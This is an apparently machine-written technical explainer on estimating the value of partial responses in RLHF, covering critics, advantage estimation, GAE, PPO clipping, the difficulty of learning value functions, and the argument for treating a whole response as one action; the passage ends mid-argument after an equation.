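# Estimating the value of unfinished text in reinforcement learning for language models, and when errors in it harm RLHF

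## Text generation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their output. Developers use it where nobody can write down a rule for a good result, such as a helpful answer or a faithful summary. People compare finished pieces of text, a network learns to imitate their comparisons, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that the network scores its text higher. The network scores the whole text, but the language model produces it one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and training has to raise or lower the probability of each token. Training therefore needs a way to relate the single score to the hundreds of token choices that led to it.

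In early RLHF systems, developers trained a second network, the critic, to predict at every point in an unfinished response the score the finished response would get. Roughly, training makes a token more likely if the estimate rises after it and less likely if the estimate falls. Researchers disagree about whether a critic can learn to estimate accurately, whether training needs these estimates, and how much harm the bad ones do. They mostly agree on the mathematics, which comes from older work on games and robots and applies to text with a few changes.

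### The RLHF pipeline

Developers start with a language model trained to predict text in a large corpus, and fine-tune it on example responses until it answers prompts in the desired format. They then sample several responses to each of many prompts, ask people which they prefer, and use these preferences to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a complete response and returns one number. Finally, they sample new responses from the language model, score them with the reward model, and update the language model to raise the scores. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy, which assigns a probability to each possible next token.

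Researchers at OpenAI assembled this pipeline between 2019 and 2022. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They asked labelers to choose the best of four complete continuations of the same input, because people in early trials could not give consistent scores on an absolute scale. Five thousand choices were enough to steer the style of short passages, and people preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original model's 86 percent of the time. But the choices were noisy. The researchers agreed with one another on about 60 percent of the four-way comparisons they did themselves, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

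Starting with supervised training became a fixed part of the method in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which dealt with summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended the method to GPT-3 and to the broad mix of instructions users typed into OpenAI's interface. The resulting models were called InstructGPT, and OpenAI credited the same methods when it announced ChatGPT, as Lambert (2026) recounts in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. By Lambert's account, training InstructGPT took roughly 10,000 instruction examples, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement-learning stage.

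The last stage needs a restraint. A reward model is reliable only for text similar to what it learned from, and a policy that moves far enough away will reach text that scores well and that people would dislike. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for departing from the starting model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy and $\rho$ a frozen copy of the model that training started from. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm's average over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so the term is called the KL penalty. In the style experiments, where labelers judged only style, the penalty also kept the passages coherent and on topic.

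Some rewards, called verifiable rewards, require no human judgment during training. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a short program can extract the final answer from a response and return 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For code, the program can run a set of tests. Lambert contrasts a request to explain opportunity cost, which is scored by judging clarity and completeness, with a request for the sum of the primes below 20, which is scored by comparing the answer with 77.

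The algorithms are nearly the same for both kinds of reward, but the predictions mean different things. With a reward of 1 or 0, the expected score of an unfinished solution is the probability that the policy will go on to solve the problem. Researchers can estimate this probability by having the policy finish the solution many times and counting the successes, which helps explain why so much of the evidence about critics comes from mathematics. A reward model's score has no such direct interpretation. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's text, so an expected score of 0.3 is meaningful only relative to other scores. A reward model can also be wrong about what people prefer, and then even a perfect forecast of its score is an imperfect forecast of what a reader would think.

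### Prefixes, tokens and a reward at the end

In reinforcement learning, an agent moves from state to state by taking actions and collects rewards along the way. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) applies these terms to text in the usual way. The state $s_t$ is the prefix, which consists of the prompt and all tokens written so far. The action $a_t$ is the next token. Adding it to the prefix gives the next state, $s_{t+1}$. The reward is zero after every token until the response ends, when the whole reward arrives.

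Text generation is an unusual environment for reinforcement learning because its transitions are deterministic. The current prefix and the chosen token fully determine the next prefix, so all the randomness comes from the policy's own sampling. In robotics, the same action can lead to different states, for example when a robot pushes off with one leg from a floor that may be slippery. With text, one can also return to any earlier state by feeding its prefix to the model again, which physical systems do not allow and most simulators are not built to do. This makes continuation sampling possible, in which the policy finishes a prefix several times and the average of the results serves as an estimate of the prefix's value.

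The return $G_t$ is the sum of the rewards from position $t$ to the end. In many problems researchers discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 for every step of delay, but in RLHF they almost always set $\gamma = 1$. Lambert argues that the reward applies to the response as a whole, so discounting would shrink the early tokens' share without good reason. With no discounting and a single reward at the end, the return is the same at every position in a response.

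The KL penalty complicates this a little. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm in the penalty splits into a sum with one term per token. Many RLHF implementations subtract each term from the reward at its token, so the critic has to predict the final score minus the penalties still to come. Kazemnejad and colleagues instead put the penalty directly into the training loss, so the reward is still just the score at the end.

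Treating each token as a separate action is optional. RLOO and GRPO treat the complete response as a single action with a single reward. Both methods compare several responses to the same prompt and have no critic. Unfinished text has a value only in the token-level description.

### Value, advantage and the policy gradient

The value of a prefix is the average return if the current policy finishes the text from there:

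$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,\right]$$

By definition, the value of unfinished text depends on the policy that will complete it. Half a proof may be flawless and still have a value near zero because the model completing it nearly always fails at the next step. As training improves the model, the value of the same half-proof rises. Value therefore differs from both a grade for the text so far and the score a reward model would give the fragment. A reward model learns from comparisons of complete responses and isn't trained to predict how a fragment will continue.

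Let $Q(s_t,a_t)$ stand for the average return once the policy has added token $a_t$ to the prefix. The advantage of the token is the difference between this and the value of the prefix, or how much better the token is than the policy's average choice at that point. Because the next prefix is certain, $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is simply the reward for the token plus the value of the prefix it leads to, and the advantage takes a very simple form:

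$$A(s_t,a_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) + r_t$$

Every token except the last has $r_t = 0$, so its advantage is the change in value it causes. When the advantages are added up over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel and the total is $R - V(s_0)$, the final reward minus the reward expected from the prompt alone. The true advantages therefore divide this difference among the tokens responsible for it. This is the credit assignment problem in reinforcement learning, and for text, knowing the value of every prefix would solve it.

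Training aims to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. One cannot differentiate the reward itself, which is only a number that comes back after the text is complete. What one can differentiate is the probability of having written that text. For any probability $p$, calculus gives $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, and the logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, so

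$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

For each token in a sampled response, the policy gradient method computes $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely, and moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the reward. Averaged over many samples, these updates approximate the gradient of expected reward, but with few samples they are very noisy. If every response to a prompt scores between 8 and 10, for example, the update pushes every token upward, and the better responses gain only because it pushes their tokens slightly harder.

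The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(s_t)$ from the return, so that responses worse than expected receive a push downward. It may look as if this must distort the gradient. It does not, provided that the baseline depends only on the prefix:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[b(s)\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\right] = b(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\frac{\nabla\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)} = b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

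The probabilities of the possible next tokens always add up to 1, so pushing all of them by the same amount has no effect on average. Any function of the prefix can therefore serve as a baseline without changing the expected gradient, though a very inaccurate one makes the gradient noisier. This argument doesn't apply to a baseline that changes with the token being evaluated.

The value $V(s_t)$ is the natural baseline to subtract from the return. For a given prefix and token, the difference averages to the advantage $A(s_t,a_t)$, which can therefore replace $R$ in the policy gradient. Lambert notes that this version has the lowest variance in theory, if one can compute the advantage accurately.

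### The critic and bootstrapping

Nobody can compute it exactly, since that would mean averaging over every possible ending. The usual substitute is the critic, a network $\hat V_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$ of its own. Developers typically take a copy of a language model and replace the layer that outputs word probabilities with one that outputs a single number, so that one pass over a response yields a prediction at every token. The copy comes from the fine-tuned starting model or, following InstructGPT, from the reward model. Training then minimizes the squared difference between prediction and observed return:

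$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \tfrac12\left(\hat V_\phi(s_t) - G_t\right)^2\right]$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the response. Squared error is the right choice because the number with the smallest average squared distance to a set of outcomes is their mean. If a critic met the same prefix a thousand times and the policy went on to succeed four hundred times, the loss would be lowest at a prediction of 0.4. In reality a long prefix seldom comes up twice, so the critic has to generalize from one outcome here and another there, while the policy whose average it should predict keeps changing. The whole apparatus now holds up to four large networks: the policy, its frozen copy, the reward model and the critic.

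The cautious way to use a critic is as a baseline, estimating the advantage as $G_t - \hat V(s_t)$. The observed return still measures the outcome, and by the argument above an error in $\hat V$ adds only noise. But the return depends on everything that happened after the token, most of which had nothing to do with it, so a mistake near the end of a response can lower the advantage estimate of a good token near the start.

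Bootstrapping avoids this by putting the critic's own later prediction in place of the observed return. In its shortest form it yields the one-step residual

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

which is the formula for the advantage with predictions in place of true values. If the predictions were exact, $\delta_t$ would be the exact advantage, free of any noise from the later course of the response. If they are not, the error at the next prefix goes straight into the estimate. That prefix contains the chosen token, so the proof about baselines offers no protection, and the expected gradient itself can shift. The critic has moved from subtracting a reference point to deciding which tokens were good.

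One can also wait for two tokens before consulting the critic, or for ten, or for any other number. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), takes a weighted average over all these waiting times. The average reduces to a discounted sum of one-step residuals:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

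With λ = 0, only the first residual remains, and the estimate relies on the critic's next prediction. With λ = 1 and no discounting, each intermediate prediction is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel and leave $G_t - \hat V(s_t)$, the return minus the critic's prediction at $s_t$. Intermediate values of λ trade noise from the return against bias from the critic.

Lambert gives λ = 0.95 as a common default for language models. Although this is close to 1, a residual one hundred tokens ahead carries a weight of only about 0.006, so the final reward of a long response hardly affects the advantage estimates for its opening sentences except through the critic's predictions. Kazemnejad and colleagues found, in mathematics experiments with checkable rewards, that λ = 1 worked best for ordinary PPO, so their strongest runs of that method did not bootstrap at all.

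### Limiting the size of each update

An algorithm then uses the advantage estimates to update the policy. Early RLHF used proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Generating text takes a lot of computation, so it helps to make several updates from one batch of responses. After the first update, though, the policy differs from the one that generated the batch. PPO corrects for this with the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. The ratio starts at 1 and drifts as updates accumulate. The policy is updated to maximize this ratio times the advantage, but without some limit, this can severely degrade the policy in a few steps.

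PPO limits policy changes by computing the product of the probability ratio and the advantage twice, once with the original ratio and once with the ratio clipped to a narrow band around 1, and keeping the smaller result. Suppose the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote it. If its advantage is positive, the objective increases as the probability rises to 0.12 and is flat above that. If its advantage is negative, the objective increases as the probability falls to 0.08 and is flat below that. Keeping the smaller result makes the objective pessimistic. It also allows mistakes to be corrected. If updates on other tokens have lowered the probability of a token with positive advantage to 0.07, for instance, the smaller product is the unclipped one, so the objective still favors raising the probability.

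Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch. According to Lambert, language-model runs now often take a single gradient step per batch, in which case the ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect. Clipping can limit only the size of a change. The sign of the advantage estimate determines its direction, so if an error in the critic gives a harmful token a positive advantage, PPO will make that token more likely in small steps.

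### A five-step solution

The first figure in Kazemnejad and colleagues' paper shows a model's response to a problem that can be solved by hand. The problem gives two nonzero real numbers $a$ and $b$ such that $(2-7i)(a+bi)$ is purely imaginary, and asks for $a/b$. The response has five steps: a plan to expand the left-hand side, the expansion $(2a+7b) + (-7a+2b)i$, the observation that the real part must be zero, the equation $2a+7b=0$, and the correct answer, $a/b = -7/2$.

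The reward is checkable, 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise, so each value is the chance of success. The researchers estimated that chance at 0.4 from the prompt alone. It was still 0.4 after the announcement, then rose to 1.0 after the expansion and stayed there.

Suppose that a critic had these values exactly right, and treat each step as one action. The credit for each step of this successful response then depends on the estimator:

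| Step | Value before | Value after | One baseline for the prompt | λ = 1 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Announces the expansion | 0.4 | 0.4 | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |
| 2. Expands the product | 0.4 | 1.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| 3. Says the real part must be zero | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Writes the equation | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Solves for the ratio | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.6 | 0 | 0 |

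A method with one baseline per prompt subtracts 0.4 from the reward of 1 and assigns the resulting +0.6 to all five steps. With λ = 1, the baseline depends on the prefix. Success is already certain by the third step, so the last three steps receive 0. The announcement still receives +0.6, because its return includes the good outcome of the later expansion. With λ = 0, each step receives the change in value that it caused, so the whole 0.6 goes to the expansion. This column adds up to $R - V(s_0) = 1 - 0.4$, as the true advantages must.

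The two columns with misplaced credit are still correct on average. From the end of step 1, the policy succeeds four times in ten. With λ = 1, the announcement gets +0.6 in those four cases and −0.4 in the other six, and $0.4 \times 0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0$. The single baseline gives the third step +0.6 every time, but success is certain from that prefix however the policy words the step. Every possible wording therefore gets the same +0.6, and the proof about baselines shows that the resulting updates cancel on average. In both cases, the misplaced credit adds noise. Any one batch tells the policy a little about the expansion but adds a lot of noise to the updates for the steps around it, and that noise takes many more responses to average out.

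The table assumes a perfect critic, which is the best case for λ = 0. With a reward model, the arithmetic would be the same, but average scores would replace probabilities. An intermediate value, λ = 0.95, would give the announcement 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 if applied step by step. In practice λ is applied token by token, which would give less to the words furthest from the expansion.

At least in mathematics, solutions normally seem to have one step that greatly changes the chance of success and several that barely affect it. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated these changes on part of MATH, a collection of competition problems, for models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters. For both models, most steps changed the chance of success little or not at all.

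## The case that the value of unfinished text is hard to learn

The five-step example assumed a critic whose values were all exactly right. A real critic has to learn the values from the responses the policy writes during training, and many developers doubt that it can learn them well. One reason is that the data are noisy and soon out of date. The other is that predicting how a piece of reasoning will end may take as much work as doing the reasoning. Nearly all the evidence comes from tasks with checkable rewards, mostly in mathematics, but the arguments about data also apply to reward models' scores.

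### One outcome per response

*LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026), a paper from Mistral AI, describes the simplest way to train a critic, which is to use a response's final reward as the target for every prefix in it. If a 2,000-token solution reaches the right answer by a lucky guess in its last line, all 2,000 prefixes get a target of 1, including those that were unlikely to lead to the right answer.

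The number of prefixes therefore overstates how much data there is. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained critics on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Each training step used 128 problems with 8 responses each, and they estimated that responses averaged about 2,048 tokens. That makes about 2.1 million prefixes per step but only 1,024 separately sampled outcomes. Luck doesn't average out within a response, because it shifts the targets for all the prefixes in the same direction. If the critic trains on the same response several times, it can also reduce its loss by memorizing the outcome and predicting it at every prefix, which doesn't help it with new responses.

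Repeated visits to the same prefix would average out the luck. The prompt gets several outcomes, 8 in this case, but the responses soon diverge. If two responses that have been identical so far pick the same next token 80 percent of the time, about 1 percent of pairs will still be identical after 20 tokens, and about one pair in 70,000 after 50. According to Shan and colleagues, exact repeats occur when models are trained as agents over several turns, but not in language-model training generally.

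### The size of the signal

How much does a single outcome reveal about a value? With a pass/fail reward, the outcome of one continuation from a prefix with value $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. This is largest at even odds, where it equals 0.25. Averaging $n$ continuations reduces it to $0.25/n$. The difference between two such averages, one for each of two prefixes, has twice that variance, so its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is

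$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

To tell apart two prefixes with values of 0.50 and 0.55, one would want a standard error of at most half the difference, or 0.025. That takes $0.5/0.025^2 = 800$ continuations of each prefix, or 1,600 in all. Training usually supplies one continuation of each, which gives a standard error of 0.71, about fourteen times the difference.

Even with 800 continuations of each text, a real difference of 0.05 would pass the conventional 5 percent significance test only about half the time. Passing it 80 percent of the time would take nearly 1,600 continuations of each.

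The critic's loss shows the same imbalance. If the true value is 0.50 and the critic predicts 0.50, the expected squared error is 0.25, all of it due to chance. If the critic predicts 0.55, the expected squared error is 0.2525, so an error as large as the difference in question raises the loss by 1 percent.

To do this calculation for a reward model's scores, we need the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores of different continuations of the same prefix. Detecting a difference $d$ at two standard errors then takes $n = 8\sigma^2/d^2$ continuations of each prefix. In the pass/fail example, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $d$ is 0.05, a tenth of a standard deviation, so $n$ is 800. A difference of a tenth of a standard deviation takes 800 continuations whatever the units of the scores, so switching from right answers to human preferences doesn't in itself make the problem easier or harder.

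However, the number of continuations needed to tell two values apart is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between them. Values that differ by 0.5 take at most 8 continuations of each prefix. If a few steps decide the outcome of most mathematical solutions, as Kazemnejad and colleagues' estimates suggest, a critic could miss all the small differences and still find the steps that matter most.

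There are also two general replies to the argument from noise. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that the return is an unbiased sample of the value. Its noise slows learning but doesn't pull the critic toward a wrong answer, and more responses will reduce it. The second reply is that the calculation above wrongly assumes a critic estimates each prefix separately. A critic starts as a copy of a language model, which already represents much of what a text means, and it can pool the outcomes of thousands of prefixes that share a feature, such as a correct intermediate result or a contradiction.

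Pooling outcomes across similar prefixes can greatly reduce the noise. Suppose that a recognizable situation comes up in one response in a thousand. The main training run of Shan and colleagues produced 204,800 responses, so it would supply about 205 outcomes for that situation. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a much larger run, in which the model R1-Zero learned from checkable rewards, without a critic, over 10,400 steps of 512 responses each. Those 5.3 million responses would supply about 5,300 outcomes. If one compared two such situations, each with even odds of success, the standard error of the difference would be 0.049 in the smaller run, nearly as large as the difference of 0.05, and 0.010 in the larger one. With enough pooling, the noise is manageable, provided that the critic groups prefixes by features that affect the outcome.

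### A target that moves

Collecting thousands of outcomes takes many training steps, and the values change in the meantime because they depend on the current policy. After an update, the old returns are samples of the old policy's value. Pooling returns over a longer period reduces noise but includes more outdated returns.

During R1-Zero's training, its average success rate on the AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, so the average value of the same prompts rose by more than 0.6. The rise was uneven. A critic with regular updates could have followed a steady rise of about 0.05 every 830 steps, but *DeepSeek-R1* records a jump in both accuracy and response length at step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens. A response with 30,000 tokens and no answer yet would have been close to failure before the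 change, but after it would have had more than 35,000 tokens left.

With a reward model, the critic's target may change for a second reason. If it includes the KL penalties still to come, these tend to grow as the policy moves away from its starting point, even if the text's quality stays the same.

A reward model doesn't have this problem, because the score of a finished response doesn't depend on which model wrote it. Shan and colleagues tested how much a critic needs to know about the policy by asking GPT-5, a far stronger model than their 8-billion-parameter policy, to estimate the policy's chance of completing partial solutions correctly. With no description of the policy, GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.164, or a typical error of about 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving GPT-5 the policy's size and average success rate, along with an instruction to infer its abilities from the partial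 solution, reduced the mean squared error to 0.129. The typical error was then 0.36, still much worse than that of a critic trained on the policy's own returns. An expert in mathematics can tell that a step is sound but still have little idea whether a particular weaker model will get the next one right.

The movement is a less serious obstacle than the noise, to the extent that the two can be separated. PPO limits each update, and the critic learns alongside the policy. In the experiments of Shan and colleagues, the conventional critic's learning rate was five times the policy's. Such a critic will lag somewhat, but the argument doesn't imply that it must lose track.

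### One wrong sign

In the five-step solution, the policy expanded $(2-7i)(a+bi)$ and got $2a+7b$ for the real part. The plus sign comes from $i^2=-1$. Changing that one character to a minus would have led the rest of the solution to the wrong answer, $a/b = 7/2$. The value would have dropped from 1.0 to nearly 0, unless the policy later corrected the mistake. Changing "expand" to "multiply out" in the first step alters more characters but would probably leave the value unchanged.

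A critic therefore has to fit a function that stays flat under most changes of wording and falls steeply at a few small ones. This is awkward for any method that relies on similar inputs having similar outputs. It also limits the pooling described above, because the correct and the incorrect expansion look like two instances of the same situation. However, a network can react sharply to a small error. In an example from Shan and colleagues, a problem about two curves with parallel tangents, the policy's work was correct up to the fourth step, where it dismissed a valid solution, and one of their critics lowered its prediction from 0.6 to 0.1. These are predictions, not measured success rates, and the drop took place over a step rather than at a single token, because the system divided text into segments averaging about 120 tokens. Language models also routinely react sharply to small changes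 when they predict the next word, since one "not" can change which continuations are likely.

Models can also correct their mistakes later in a response. *DeepSeek-R1* describes predicting the eventual reward from a partial response as "inherently difficult, especially when only the final outcome reward is available". The paper says this is even harder for models trained for long reasoning, because they tend to revise or contradict what they wrote earlier. A sign error early in the response may therefore have no effect on the final reward.

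The policy's ability to correct its own mistakes is a good reason to expect noisy returns, but it is less clear that it makes the values harder to learn. A critic only has to estimate how often the policy corrects a mistake, not whether it will do so this time. If the policy consistently corrected half of its sign errors, the outcome after a sign error would be as unpredictable as a coin toss, but the correct value would simply be 0.5. The values are hard to learn because the chance of a correction varies with the problem, the error and the stage of training.

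### What a single pass can compute

Some values would be hard to obtain even with unlimited data, because of the calculation they require. Venkatraman and colleagues trained a model to solve Sudoku by filling in one cell per turn. To value a half-filled grid, the critic has to determine whether it can still be completed correctly, which the researchers say amounts to solving much of the puzzle. The policy can spend thousands of tokens reasoning about its next move, while an ordinary critic has to produce its estimate in one pass through the network.

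Shan and colleagues turn this into a formal argument using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. The class P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A problem is P-complete if it belongs to P and every other problem in P can be translated into it using very little memory. Researchers widely believe that P-complete problems have no fast parallel solution, and that adding processors therefore cannot replace working through the steps in order.

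The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that highly parallel logic circuits can solve when their depth, the longest chain of gates from input to output, stays constant as the input grows and the number of gates grows at most polynomially. The gates can take any number of inputs and compute AND, OR, NOT or majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A transformer, the kind of network used for language models, also has a fixed depth, with the same number of layers for a prompt of ten tokens as for one of ten thousand. Shan and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer making a single prediction cannot compute anything outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$ if its width grows at most polynomially, and the precision of its numbers at most logarithmically, with the length of the input.

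The remaining piece, a value function that is P-complete, comes from *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023). Its decision problem starts with a circuit of $n$ nodes whose values are all unknown. At each turn, the agent picks a node, and the node's value is filled in if its inputs are known. The agent earns a reward if the final node turns out to be 1. Acting well is easy, because the agent only has to pick a node whose inputs are known. But predicting the reward at the start requires working out the output of the whole circuit, which is a standard P-complete problem. If each of a thousand nodes depends on the one before, the obvious way to find the output takes a thousand steps in order, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for every circuit.

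Feng and Zhong extend the construction so that any P-complete problem can replace the circuit. If TC0 and P are different classes, no network of fixed depth and polynomial width can represent these value functions for inputs of every length, even though such a network can represent the best policy. Both papers assume without proof that the classes differ. Shan and colleagues take the result to suggest that enlarging a conventional critic will help little, which they went on to test, and that a critic should write out some reasoning before it gives a number.

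The argument identifies a real asymmetry. A policy that writes out its reasoning performs one pass per token and can build on its earlier results, while a critic has to anticipate the result of all those passes in one. But as an explanation of why critics do badly in practice, it has several gaps:

- It is a worst-case result about inputs of unlimited length. It leaves open how well a network could do on most prefixes of a few thousand tokens, and a critic can be useful without being right about every one.
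- It concerns the value under the best possible policy, while a critic estimates the value under the current one. In the circuit problem the two coincide once the policy follows the easy rule. A language model that succeeds 30 percent of the time is a different case, and rough signs of difficulty may go a long way toward predicting its results.
- The difficulty lies mainly in the early steps. Feng and Zhong remark, about a related construction, that the value at the last step is just the reward for that step. In the circuit problem, too, the state gradually fills with computed results until the critic can simply read off the answer. The prefix of a long solution fills with intermediate results in the same way.
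- The policy isn't always the easy part. In another of Feng and Zhong's constructions, the agent either assigns true or false to the variables of a logical formula or gives up at the start for a smaller reward. There the best policy and its value are equally hard to represent.

Feng and Zhong also ran experiments on four simulated robotics tasks that they had not designed for the purpose. They trained an agent on each task, then fitted networks of various sizes to its policy, its values, the rewards and the motion of the simulated body. The values had the largest relative error in every case, followed by the policy. So the ordering holds beyond the special constructions, but these were small networks that controlled simulated robots and did not write text.

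The argument is harder to apply to preference rewards. A conventional reward model scores a complete response in a single pass, so a single-pass network can, by construction, compute that score. The value of unfinished text can still be hard to compute, as it is in the circuit problem, where the reward is also easy to compute. If people mainly reward a clear structure and a polite tone, the first paragraph contains much of the information a critic needs. But if they reward a correct conclusion, the critic faces the same difficulty as it does when evaluating half a proof.

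### The comparison with Go

Value networks worked in Go despite similar obstacles, which suggests that the obstacles are not decisive for language models. As Venkatraman and colleagues note, AlphaGo and AlphaZero, the programs that mastered the game, each used a value network to guide their search through possible moves. A game of Go also has a single outcome after many moves, positions seldom recur after the opening, one stone can decide the game, and the values change as a program learns by playing against itself. The complexity argument applies too, because deciding who wins under perfect play on boards of any size is known to be at least as hard as every problem in P. Yet a network of fixed depth gave useful estimates on the ordinary board.

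One answer is that game-playing programs can collect data quickly. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ProAct*, trained language models at the Chinese company Tencent to play puzzle games such as 2048 and Sokoban. They note that earlier game-playing programs typically had policies with only millions of parameters and could quickly collect millions of moves for the critic to learn from. Their own 4-billion-parameter language model took three to six seconds to reason about one move, so a single copy would need five to ten weeks to make a million moves. Yu and colleagues blame this shortage of data for the high variance of critics' estimates. If they are right, the obstacle is a shortage of computing power, which better hardware and larger budgets can reduce. When games are quick to play, developers can also train on just one position from each, so that no two targets depend on the outcome of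 the same game.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports a failed attempt to copy AlphaGo's method. The developers had the model divide its answers into marked reasoning steps, used a previously trained value model to guide a search over possible steps, and trained both the policy and the value model on the resulting answers before the next round. Text offered far more possible continuations than a board game. Limiting the number of continuations at each point kept the search manageable but could trap it among mediocre solutions. The value model guided every step, so the results depended on its quality, and the paper states that "training a fine-grained value model is inherently difficult". DeepSeek couldn't reproduce the repeated improvement of the value model that had made AlphaGo better.

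The paper's conclusion is more modest than that sentence suggests. It reports that search with a pre-trained value model can improve answers when the model is in use, but that repeated rounds of search and training failed to keep improving the model. It also warns that its failures do not show that these approaches can't produce good reasoning models. Its account of the attempt gives no figures for the value model's accuracy. Guiding a search is also more demanding than serving as a baseline, where an error in the critic adds noise to the update but doesn't determine the next step.

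The exchange most often cited against DeepSeek's view comes from *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 podcast interview by Dwarkesh Patel. Patel suggested to Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and co-wrote the AlphaGo paper, that the range of possible trajectories might be too wide for a network to learn the value of an intermediate point. He attributed the idea to the R1 paper and added that a model writing code often has a wrong idea and then goes back. This combined two separate arguments from the paper, which presents the size of the space as an obstacle to search and the habit of revision as an obstacle to predicting the reward. Sutskever replied that it sounded like a "lack of faith in deep learning". He said that learning such values might be difficult but was "nothing deep learning can't do", and that he fully expected developers to use value functions in the future if they weren't already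 doing so.

Sutskever supported his view with an illustration rather than an experiment. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and a model that rates a line of reasoning as unpromising after a thousand steps could likewise learn from this before it reaches an answer. His confidence is compatible with the complexity result, which restricts only networks that answer in a single pass, without reasoning first. It is harder to reconcile with the word "inherently" in DeepSeek's paper. However, he said later in the conversation with Patel that anything one can do with a value function one can also do without it, "just more slowly".

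## The case for treating a whole response as one action

If the values of unfinished text are hard to learn, one option is to train without them. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), a study from the AI company Cohere, makes the main argument for this in RLHF, which is that a response is better described as a single choice than as hundreds of successive ones. If the policy makes one choice per prompt, there are no intermediate states, so no prefix needs a value.

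### One choice per prompt

The reward model gives a reward only to the complete response. Earlier tokens receive only their terms of the KL penalty, which Ahmadian and colleagues dismiss as not meaningful. Treating the whole response as one action also matches older models of human choice, in which a person picks one option in a given situation. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) connects RLHF to such models, which researchers first used for perception experiments and for people's choices of urban transport. In RLHF, the prompt is the situation and the possible responses are the options.

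The next step concerns the deterministic transitions. A language model writing a single response gets no news from outside along the way, so drawing its tokens one at a time is equivalent to drawing the whole response at once from a very long list. Researchers call a problem with one choice and one reward a bandit problem, after the slot machine. (The equivalence fails for agents that call tools or talk with a user over several turns, because part of their text then comes from outside.)

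With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{270}$ possible responses of 60 tokens. Earlier researchers had often found simple policy-gradient methods too noisy to handle so many options. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that those experiments started from random or weak models, whereas RLHF starts from a model that already writes well. In their fine-tuned Llama model, after the first token, the most likely next token had about 60 percent of the probability on average, and the top 16 had more than 90 percent.

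This concentration reduces noise because sampling a token that was nearly certain hardly changes the policy. The network gives every token a raw score and converts the scores to probabilities. The derivative of a token's log probability with respect to its own score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so it is only 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99. By this argument, if the gradient already has fairly little noise, there is little reason to accept a critic's errors to reduce it further.

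However, a 60% probability for the top token still leaves plenty of variety. If the top token had that probability at each of 60 positions, the policy would write the most likely sequence about once in 20 trillion responses. The measurements make it plausible that the noise is tolerable, but only training runs can show whether it is.

Treating the response as one action changes less in the update than one might expect, because a response's log probability is a sum over its tokens:

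$$(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_t (R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

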